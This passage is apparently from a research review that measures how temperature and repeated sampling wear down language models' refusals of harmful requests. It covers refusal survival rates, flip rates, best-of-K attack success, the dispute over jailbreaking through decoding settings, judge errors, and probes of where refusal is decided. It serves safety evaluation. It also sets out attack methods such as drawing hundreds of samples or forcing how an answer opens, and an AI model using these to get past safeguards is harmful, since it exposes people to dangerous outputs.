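| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
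| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Average survival across the seven models falls from 96.8% at T = 1 to 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2. For a single model and request set, survival at T = 2 ranges from 84.0% (Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak) to 97.9% (Gemma 4 12B on JailbreakBench).

The models lose refusals at different temperatures. Qwen2.5 loses about 5% of its refusals by T = 1 and less than another 4% by T = 2. Llama loses less than 1% by T = 1 but almost 8% by T = 2. Part of this difference may come from truncation settings, which varied by model. Qwen2.5 sampled from at most 20 tokens at each step. Llama used a different rule because nearly all its answers at T = 2 were degenerate under its default settings.

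Sampling also overturns some refusals more easily than others. Among harmful requests that Qwen2.5 had refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of the answers at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every request had the same risk, about 47% would produce at least one non-refusal in ten draws. The actual figure for all its refusals was 25.1%, so a smaller number of requests must account for many of the non-refusals.

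### Refusals lost and refusals gained

The survival rate starts at 100% by definition and can only fall, because it covers only requests that the model refused under greedy decoding. If the model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding but refuses it at T = 2, the table above doesn't show that change.

A model could therefore comply with many requests it refuses under greedy decoding without complying more often overall. In the earlier example, with half the requests at a margin of +2 and half at -2, the model at T = 2 refuses only 73% of the requests it refuses under greedy decoding, yet average compliance stays at 50%.

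Howard and colleagues also scored every answer against the label that came with the request, which captures changes in both directions. Combining their figures for all 1,300 harmful requests gives the net change in each model's refusal rate:

| Model | Refused, greedy | Refused, T = 2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 75.7% | -2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.3% | 85.0% | -2.3 |
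| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.6% | 80.0% | -8.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.5% | 82.3% | -1.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 86.7% | 80.8% | -5.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79.2% | 78.3% | -0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 76.0% | -2.5 |

The average refusal rate fell 3.5 percentage points, from 83.2% to 79.7%. At T = 2, the rate was lower in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and request set, unchanged in one, and higher in two, both with Gemma 4 E2B.

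The published figures for Qwen2.5 are detailed enough to count lost and gained refusals separately. With greedy decoding, the model refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful requests. In an average pass through the requests at T = 2, it no longer refused about 76 of those, but it did refuse about 41 of the other 281. The net loss was about 35 refusals, less than half the roughly 76 that the survival rate counts.

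The survival rate also counts refusals of harmless requests, so some of its decline is an improvement. Judging by the labels, about 11% of the seven models' greedy refusals were of harmless requests. At T = 2, Qwen2.5 lost more than a quarter of its refusals of harmless requests, compared with about 7% of its refusals of harmful ones.

Even the net figures don't measure compliance directly, because Howard and colleagues count an incoherent answer as a failure to refuse. Qwen3.8's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 8.7 points, but the rate at which it answered harmless requests also fell, from 90.9% to 83.2%. If the model had simply shifted from refusing to complying, it would have answered more of the harmless requests. As much as 7.2% of its answers in one group of requests were degenerate, so its compliance probably rose by less than 8.7 points.

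Errors by the judges could have the opposite effect. Howard and colleagues had three people label 50 of the answers, and the majority label matched the label from the panel of judge models on 45. For the other five, the panel's label was "refusal" and the majority's was not. The panel's label was "refusal" for 25 of the 50 answers, so the majority disagreed with one in five of those labels.

Such errors matter more at high temperatures if they are concentrated in unusually worded answers, because Qwen2.5's refusals became less standard as the temperature rose. The share of its answers that the panel called refusals, but that matched none of the refusal phrases on the researchers' lists, grew from 6.5% at T = 1 to 18.5% at T = 2. Over the same range, coherent non-refusals grew only from 4.3% to 6.2%, a rise of 1.9 percentage points. If one in five of the oddly worded refusals were really non-refusals,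 the true rise would be about 4.3 points. Fifty answers are too few to establish that error rate, but the example shows how much the judge's errors could change a small effect.

A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. Raising the temperature rarely made a harmless answer harmful. When Howard and colleagues checked requests that had received harmless answers under greedy decoding, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the answers at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model.

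### Size of the effect and untested models

Raising the temperature to as high as T = 1 probably raises average compliance by between zero and three percentage points. Broadwater's first test found a rise of about two points in failures, and the four-model test found no clear rise up to T = 0.8. Qwen2.5's results give a rough upper limit for another model. At T = 1, 4.3% of its answers to the harmful requests it had refused under greedy decoding were coherent non-refusals. These made up 3.4% of its answers to all 1,300 harmful requests, so its rate of coherent non-refusals rose by at most 3.4 points, and by less if it also refused some requests that it had answered under greedy decoding.

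Attacks may be an exception, because they can bring a model closer to being equally likely to comply or refuse. The clearest trends at or below T = 1 come from Chan and colleagues' attack prompts, where compliance rose with temperature in some cases and fell in others. Prasad and Pal's work suggests that the averages of less robust models can also hide many changes in their responses to individual requests.

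The direction is clearer above T = 1. All seven models in the refusal-gated decoding study refused fewer harmful requests at T = 2 than under greedy decoding, by 1 to 9 points. Some of that drop is due to incoherent text, and the judges may have missed some compliance. Among older models, Chouldechova and colleagues found a clearer rise in the one-shot rate for Llama 2 7B than for Llama 2 13B.

All these measurements above T = 1 come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they may not apply to much larger models. Howard and colleagues also switched reasoning off in the five models that offer it, so their results don't cover models that reason before answering.

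Broadwater's comparison included only one closed model, GPT-4o, and tested it at temperatures up to 0.8. The newest closed models are harder to test. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted an error message showing that OpenAI's system rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepted only the default of 1.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, ignores any temperature a user sets for Claude Opus 4.7. Finding the same compliance rate at every temperature setting there would therefore be as uninformative as finding it for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

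## Do individual requests change outcome while the average stays flat?

Many individual requests do change outcome. Larsen sent the same harmful requests to four open models 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got answers with different labels across those runs. These changes became more common as the temperature rose, but average compliance did not rise steadily with it.

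Most flips were between neighbouring labels, such as refusal and partial compliance. Only about 4% of requests got both an outright refusal and a fully compliant answer. Even so, a request that rarely gets a compliant answer can be a problem if someone sends it hundreds of times.

### Twenty answers to each request

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections. The requests had no added text to get round a model's safeguards. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, applied the three labels described earlier.

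The study's main measure, the Safety Stability Index, is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label:

index = (answers with the most common label) / (all answers)

If a request gets 12 refusals, 5 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, its index is 12/20, or 0.6. The index is 1 when all the answers have the same label and about a third when the three labels are equally common. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. A request flips if its answers don't all have the same label.

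The index measures consistency, not safety. A request that gets a compliant answer all 20 times has a perfect score.

| Model | Average index | Requests that flip | Unstable requests | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

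Qwen 3 refused far more often than the other models but had the highest flip rate, while Gemma refused least often and had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a high average refusal rate doesn't guarantee consistent refusals.

The table pools all four temperatures, so a flip in it could come from a change of temperature or from different draws at the same temperature. To separate the two, Larsen also counted flips among the five answers at each temperature:

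| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, and about half of the increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3. Llama's rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's hardly changed after T = 0.3. (The flips at T = 0 can't come from random draws. They come from small numerical differences between runs and from inconsistent labelling.)

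The average index fell much less, from 0.977 to 0.942. On average, the number of answers out of five that shared the most common label fell from about 4.9 to 4.7. The two measures differ because one answer with a different label makes a request flip but lowers its index only a little.

The flip rate also depends on how many answers the researcher draws. If a request has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label each time, it will flip in about 23% of sets of five answers and 64% of sets of 20. The rates in the second table would therefore have been higher with more answers, and flip rates from studies with different numbers of answers aren't comparable.

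Compliance followed a different pattern from flips and was lowest at T = 1, where 3.0% of answers were fully compliant. Larsen's label counts imply an average of about 6% across all answers. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may have produced less coherent answers that didn't engage with the request. The judge had no label for incoherent text, so this can't be confirmed from the labels, and the drop is poor evidence that a higher temperature makes a model safer.

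### How large the changes are

Many safety tests use only two labels, safe and unsafe. After Larsen rescored the answers this way, the flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

These three figures imply that 4.3% of requests (17.8% + 11.4% - 24.9%) got both refusals and full compliance. Those requests flip whether partial answers count as refusals or as compliance. Every other request that changed outcome got partial answers and either refusals or full compliance, so it flips under only one of the two rules. Adding the flip rates under the two rules counts only the first group twice, so the sum exceeds the overall flip rate by that group's share.

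| Labels among a request's 20 answers | Share of requests, average of four models |
|---|---|
| One label only | 75.1% |
| Refusal and partial compliance | 13.5% |
| Partial compliance and compliance | 7.1% |
| Both refusal and compliance | 4.3% |

More than half of the flips are thus between refusing and giving limited information with caveats. Some of these may reflect real differences in how much the model helped, but others may be nearly identical answers that received different labels because the distinction between the labels is vague.

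Larsen also counted the combinations of request and model in which the model complied fully at least once in 20 answers. There were 454 out of 3,504, or 13%. In 11.4% of all combinations (the flip rate), the model complied fully in some answers but not all, which leaves only about 1.6% in which it complied fully all 20 times. In the remaining 87%, it never complied fully.

Most requests that ever got full compliance got it only some of the time. A test with one answer per request would have found full compliance on about 6% of requests, less than half the 13% that Larsen found with 20 answers per request.

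### Which requests flip

Requests involving copyright were the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests by subject, using keywords:

| Subject | Requests | Average index | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while it is unclear whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm. If so, copyright requests would have refusal margins close to zero, where a random draw can easily change the outcome.

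Flips are less worrying when the request is to copy a copyrighted passage than when it is to help build a bomb, so it matters how many involve copyright. Copyright requests make up 12.8% of the set. Llama's flip rate is 27.3%, so even if every copyright request flipped, most of its flips would involve other requests. Gemma's flip rate is 18.4%, so copyright requests could account for more than two thirds of its flips.

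Wording also weakly predicts stability. Requests containing words such as "hack" or "bomb" tended to be more stable, and requests of several sentences tended to be less stable. Larsen trained a simple classifier on features like these. Given one stable and one unstable request, it would pick out the unstable one about 73% of the time, versus 50% by guessing.

Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations between -0.47 and -0.70. Larsen takes this as a sign that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. That may be true, but part of the correlation follows from how the stability index is calculated. A request that always gets a refusal has an index of 1, and one that gets a compliant answer 20% of the time can't have an index above 0.8. Since few requests get compliant answers most of the time, more compliance usually means a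 lower index.

### The dispute over decoding settings

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues argued that changing the decoding settings was enough to get past the safeguards of open models. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% against the chat version of Llama 2 13B. An established attack, which adds an optimized string of text to each request, succeeded 31% of the time.

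The two percentages measured different things. Huang's team judged one answer to each request for the established attack, but their own method drew 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the method counted as successful if a judge marked that answer as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two percentages to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

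The effect of so many attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has probability p of complying with a request each time, and the draws are independent. The probability that it doesn't comply on one attempt is 1 - p, and the probability that it doesn't comply on any of K attempts is (1 - p) multiplied by itself K times. The probability of at least one compliant answer is therefore

best-of-K = 1 - (1 - p)^K

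If p is 0.01 and K is 392, then 0.99^392 is about 0.02, and the best-of-K rate is 98%.

| Chance of compliance per answer | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| p = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

A success rate of 89% could therefore arise even if no setting made any single answer more likely to comply. To find out whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's experiment in the test described earlier. They sampled 49 answers to each request under each setting, so they could calculate each setting's one-shot and best-of-49 rates.

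The one-shot rate for Llama 2 13B mostly stayed near 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, because some requests went from having almost no chance of compliance to having a small chance. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern with a second set of 160 requests. They concluded that the high success rates came from combining more random settings with many attempts, not from the settings alone.

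This conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature. Some of the increase in the 7B model's best-of-49 rate could therefore come from a higher average, not only from a wider spread. Decoding settings seem to affect single answers, but much less than a reader might infer from a success rate of 89%.

Repeated attempts alone can do almost as well as some elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and found a best-of-50 rate of 83%. Another team had tested 17 attacks with the same requests, and the most successful reached a reported 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. However, many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities was clearly for something that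 OpenAI's policy prohibited. The 83% is therefore useful for comparing methods but is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### How a flat average can hide a rising best-of-K rate

Suppose a test has 100 requests. At a low temperature, the model always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80. At a higher temperature, it complies with the first 20 in 80% of answers and with the other 80 in 5% of answers. The one-shot rate is 20% at both temperatures, because the first group's contribution falls from 20 to 16 percentage points while the second group's rises from 0 to 4.

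| | One-shot rate | Best-of-5 rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Higher temperature | 20% | 38% | 94% |

The best-of-K rate rises because the losses and gains don't have equal effects on it. Five attempts are almost certain to succeed at least once if each has an 80% chance, so the first group loses practically nothing. In the second group, going from no chance to a 5% chance makes success likely over 49 attempts. (This is a different case from the cancelling margins described earlier, but the average conceals the changes in the same way.)

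We therefore can't predict the best-of-K rate from the average one-shot rate. In the example, the true best-of-5 rate is 20% at the low temperature and 38% at the higher one, but applying the formula to the 20% average gives 67%. The formula gives the right answer only if every request has the same chance of compliance.

Requests with very low chances of compliance largely determine how the best-of-K rate grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this relationship in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and checked it against data from repeated attacks on several commercial and open models. For a single request, the chance that all K attempts fail drops exponentially as K grows. The average of this chance over many requests can fall much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

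If the number of requests with a given p is proportional to p^(b - 1) when p is close to zero, then for large K the share of requests without a success after K attempts falls in proportion to 1/K^b. If b is 1, so the values of p are spread evenly near zero, doubling the number of attempts halves the share that remains. If b is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception among the models tested. The attacks succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so the success rate rose faster than this rule predicts.

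A small effect of temperature on the average could thus matter a lot over repeated attempts. If a higher temperature moved half of all requests from a 0% to a 1% chance of compliance, the one-shot rate would rise by only half a percentage point, but the share of requests that get compliance at least once in 392 attempts would rise by 49 points.

Howard and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show a similar contrast above T = 1. The model refused only slightly fewer harmful requests at T = 2 than under greedy decoding. But among the requests it refused under greedy decoding, the share that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers was nearly five times as high at T = 2 as at T = 1.

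### More answers at a fixed temperature

A high best-of-K rate doesn't require a high temperature. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B at a fixed temperature of 0.2. They drew five answers to each request, then 150 new ones in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
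| Unsafe answers, 5 per request | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per request | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with any unsafe answer, 5 per request | 771 (13.5%) | 84 (1.5%) |
| Requests with any unsafe answer, 150 per request | 1,554 (27.3%) | 290 (5.1%) |

Drawing more answers per request hardly changed the share of unsafe answers, because extra answers only make the estimate of the same average more precise. But the number of requests with at least one unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

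Unsafe answers were also concentrated in a minority of requests. Qwen gave at least one unsafe answer to only 27% of requests within 150 attempts each. If every request had the same 7.5% chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt, practically all of them would have produced one.

These differences between requests seem to last. Of the 771 requests that got an unsafe answer from Qwen in the first run, 764 got another in the second. Broadwater and Broadwater also used the requests' text to predict which requests with no unsafe answers in the first run would get some in the second. Of the tenth they ranked riskiest for Qwen, 41% did, compared with 16% overall. Simply looking for requests similar in meaning to those that had already got unsafe answers worked almost as well.

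With far more attempts, even models that nearly always refuse produce some harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plain harmful requests from another set, StrongREJECT. They compared one greedy answer to each request with 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | Any harmful answer in 10,000 |
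|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to temperature. Models with similar results on single answers can still differ greatly when sampled repeatedly. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave harmful greedy answers almost as often as Llama 3.1 8B, but under repeated sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to far fewer requests than Llama did.

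### Mistakes add up as well

The best-of-K rate counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of its K answers, so the judge's mistakes add up as K grows. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. With 10,000 answers per request, an error rate of one in 10,000 would have the same effect. The high rates that Angell and colleagues found could therefore include many false alarms. However, judge errors alone would explain the large differences between models only if the judge made them much more often for some models than for others.

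Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October, compared several judges on repeated answers. They asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without an attack and at a single temperature. When the model gave only one answer to each request, none of the three automated judges found a success. With 100 answers, they disagreed widely:

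| How the answers were checked | Requests with a success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with written scoring rules | 50% |
| Manual check | About 42% |

The phrase search counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so it accepted some incoherent text that just repeated words from the request. The manual check was informal and relied on an author's judgment, so the 42% is a rough estimate. But the manual check agreed closely with the Qwen3 judge on the requests that the judge had counted as successes.

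If the manual estimate is roughly right, about two in five requests that never succeeded with single answers succeeded with repeated ones. This is a large increase, but the phrase search would have made it look more than twice as large. The experiment used only one temperature, so it doesn't show whether temperature affects the result.

The 80% also bears on the dispute over decoding settings. The classifier behind it is the judge that Huang's team released, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used in their replication. Huang's team noticed that the judge flagged some answers consisting only of special tokens, and removed them. If it also flags other kinds of incoherent text, it will make more mistakes at high temperatures, because models produce more such text there. For some requests that appeared to go from no chance of compliance to a small one, the model may then have only gone from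 refusing to sometimes producing nonsense.

The choice of judge and the number of attempts can change which attack seems best. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, but 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge. In many cases the model had only translated the request back into English. In another comparison, one attack beat a second by 64% to 32%, but lost by 16% to 66% after the researchers limited both to five candidate answers. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could make, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

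### Which rate matters for which risk

The one-shot rate matters most when many people each ask once. If a model receives a million harmful requests and complies with 5% on average, it gives about 50,000 compliant answers. That total is the same whether every request has a 5% chance of success or 5% of requests always succeed. For harms that grow with volume, such as spam or harassment, a flat one-shot rate is therefore fairly good evidence that changing the temperature won't make the problem much worse.

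The best-of-K rate matters when one person can keep asking and needs only one useful answer. For example, if a model gives useful instructions for a weapon once, 99 refusals don't undo the harm. A flat one-shot rate is little reassurance here, because the chance of getting one useful answer over many attempts may still rise with temperature.

Rare failures can also matter when nobody repeats a request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use process billions a day. The probability of at least one harmful answer among n different requests, each asked once, is

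1 - (1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × ... × (1 - p_n)

where p_1 is the chance of a harmful answer to the first request, and so on. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to about 63%. A test of 1,000 similar requests would find nothing 99.9% of the time. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, stress that such failures matter especially for high-stakes risks, where even one can be catastrophic.

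When someone tries several requests once each and every chance of success is small, the probability that at least one succeeds depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances, which is the average one-shot rate multiplied by the number of requests. That probability would therefore stay nearly the same if a higher temperature spread the chances out without changing their average. The spread does matter to someone who repeats a single request, because the result depends on that request's own chance of success.

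Jones and colleagues also measure the highest chance that any single request produces a harmful answer, and the share of requests whose chance exceeds a chosen threshold. The two measures can move in opposite directions as the temperature rises. In the example with 100 requests, the highest chance falls from 100% to 80%, while the share of requests with at least a 1% chance rises from 20% to 100%.

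The best-of-K rate can overstate the danger if the user can't tell which answer is useful. In Chouldechova and colleagues' replication, the success rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the harmfulness judge, chose the answer. But Huang's team had trained the scoring model and the judge in the same way, so they may make the same mistakes. Someone looking for technical instructions would have to recognize a correct answer among many refusals and plausible errors, and none of these success rates measures how often a person could do that.

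## When a model answers directly, is refusal settled before the first word?

Under greedy decoding, refusal is largely settled before the first word. Once the network has processed a request, its internal state predicts almost perfectly whether the greedy answer will be a refusal, and changing that state can reverse the outcome. Sampling at a high temperature can still produce something other than the predicted refusal, though more often it only changes the wording.

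### Predicting a refusal from the prompt

Howard and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. For each of their seven models, they took 1,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and recorded whether the greedy answer was a refusal. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the residual stream at that token by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of refusal.

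On 500 other requests, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refused request than to a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers chose each probe's layer using the same 500 requests, so the figures are slightly inflated.

The probes also worked as practical filters. With a cautious threshold, they marked 205 to 275 of the 500 requests, depending on the model, as safe to treat as non-refusals. No model actually refused more than one of the requests marked this way.

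Anyone could also predict a greedy refusal by running the model, but the probe's success shows that a weighted sum of activations is enough, even several layers before the last one. The best layer was 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the probe's training labels came only from greedy answers. A request with a refusal margin of 1 and a request with a margin of 8 both get a greedy refusal, so they have the same label. It would be useful to check whether the refusals that sampling overturns have lower probe scores.

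### Does the probe read harmfulness or refusal?

Since half the requests were harmful, a probe could predict refusal fairly well by detecting harm alone. In a test set from the same source, Llama refused 73.7% of the harmful requests and 5.8% of the harmless ones. The harmful or harmless label alone would predict those refusals with an AUROC of about 0.85, counting ties as half. Llama's probe scored 0.996 on similar requests, so it almost certainly uses more than the label. It might still be detecting how harmful a request is, if Llama refuses the worst requests and answers milder ones.

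Another method in the same study suggests that detecting harm is different from predicting refusal. It applies a more flexible probe, trained to flag harmful requests, to the same token. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, this probe flagged 72 of the 96 requests that Qwen2.5 answered, so using its flags to predict refusal would have been wrong for those 72.

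Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the software adds to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. At the end of the user's text, requests clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was still closer to other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused them. Howard's team placed its probe at the end of the prompt.

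Zhao's team also added a question to harmless requests, such as whether the request could cause harm, and then changed the model's internal state. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though that same push makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. So the model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

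The clustering evidence may partly reflect punctuation if the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the end of the user's text in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them, the particular token that ended the text explained the readings. Zhao's steering test is less exposed to this problem because it measures what happens when the direction changes.

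A probe at the end of the prompt could also pick up features of the text. Howard's team trained a separate readout to identify ten kinds of harm in Qwen2.5. Its average AUROC was 0.937 at block 22 but already 0.903 at block 0, before nearly all the model's processing, so much of this information must come fairly directly from the words of the request.

One way to control for this is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made this comparison for a different kind of refusal, where a model declines a factual question instead of making up an answer. The probe beat the best text-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between test splits. Howard's team compared its system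 with text classifiers that detect harmful requests, but a text classifier trained to predict each model's own refusals would be a fairer baseline.

The harm signal seems to contribute to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the internal state between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Swapping a broad set of moral directions reproduced 66% of the effect of a full swap on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. So refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and on information outside these moral directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, swapping the broad set reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal.

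The probe at the end of the prompt therefore probably detects something close to a decision to refuse, based partly on a judgment of harm. The size of each contribution is unclear and seems to differ between models.

### Why the opening words carry so much

The wording of a refusal becomes visible only after the model has started writing. Howard's team applied the logit lens, a layer-by-layer readout of the next token, to 17 of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at block 18, in 14 at block 22 and in all 17 by block 23.

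In Qwen2.5, the order of the tokens shows that the decision comes before the wording. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, while the logit lens reads the state two tokens later, after the model has written "I'm". The layer numbers don't show this order, because the probe also reads block 22.

Refusals often open with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. They also compared chat models with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' next-token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

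If an answer opens with a refusal, a model will often continue refusing, even without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi's team started the model's answers with various refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. In ordinary text, help rarely follows "I cannot help with that", so the base model had already learned to continue the refusal.

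Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* to explain why training changes mainly the first tokens. When a model learns to imitate an example refusal, the push on the logit of each correct token is proportional to 1 - p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.95 if the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 for a later word in the refusal that it gives a probability of 0.95.

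Their proof assumes that these later probabilities approach 1, but in real text they don't. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next word in a refusal rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. The argument therefore explains why later tokens get less training, but not why they would get almost none.

A different training method can affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one in three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The findings on Llama 2 may therefore not apply to newer models.

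### What sampling at T = 2 changes

If safety training works mainly through the opening of a response, random sampling should weaken it. Qi's team suggests that repeated sampling with varied settings finds harmful answers because some draws miss the refusal opening, and the model then continues from a different one.

At T = 2, Qwen2.5 often departs from its usual refusal opening. Howard's team sampled eight answers at that temperature to each of 91 harmful requests that got a standard refusal under greedy decoding. In 57% of the samples, the first four tokens were the same as in the greedy answer. Another 19% opened with a different known refusal phrase, and 24% didn't match any refusal phrase on the team's list.

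Most of that 24% were probably still refusals. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 kept 93.4% of its JailbreakBench refusals at T = 2. If 43% of samples leave the greedy opening and fewer than 7% stop being coherent refusals, then at most about one in six of those departures ends the refusal. Over the full set of requests, the share of answers that began with a standard refusal phrase fell by 25 percentage points between T = 1 and T = 2, while the share of coherent non-refusals rose by about two points.

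When sampling picks an unusual first token, the model usually still refuses. This makes sense if refusal is still the more likely continuation after that token. At each new token, the attention layers can use the stored states of the whole prompt, so the information that would have led to "I'm sorry" is still available after the model has written something else.

In related work, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through an answer, the markers that normally open the model's turn, and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate as the answer grew longer. The markers gave a much clearer signal than the last generated word, so the network can retain an assessment of harm that the latest word doesn't reveal.

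Howard's team also looked for internal signs of the change using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked one refusal-related feature at layer 19 and one at layer 27, then counted how often each was active over the first four tokens of the answer.

| | Layer 19 feature | Layer 27 feature |
|---|---|---|
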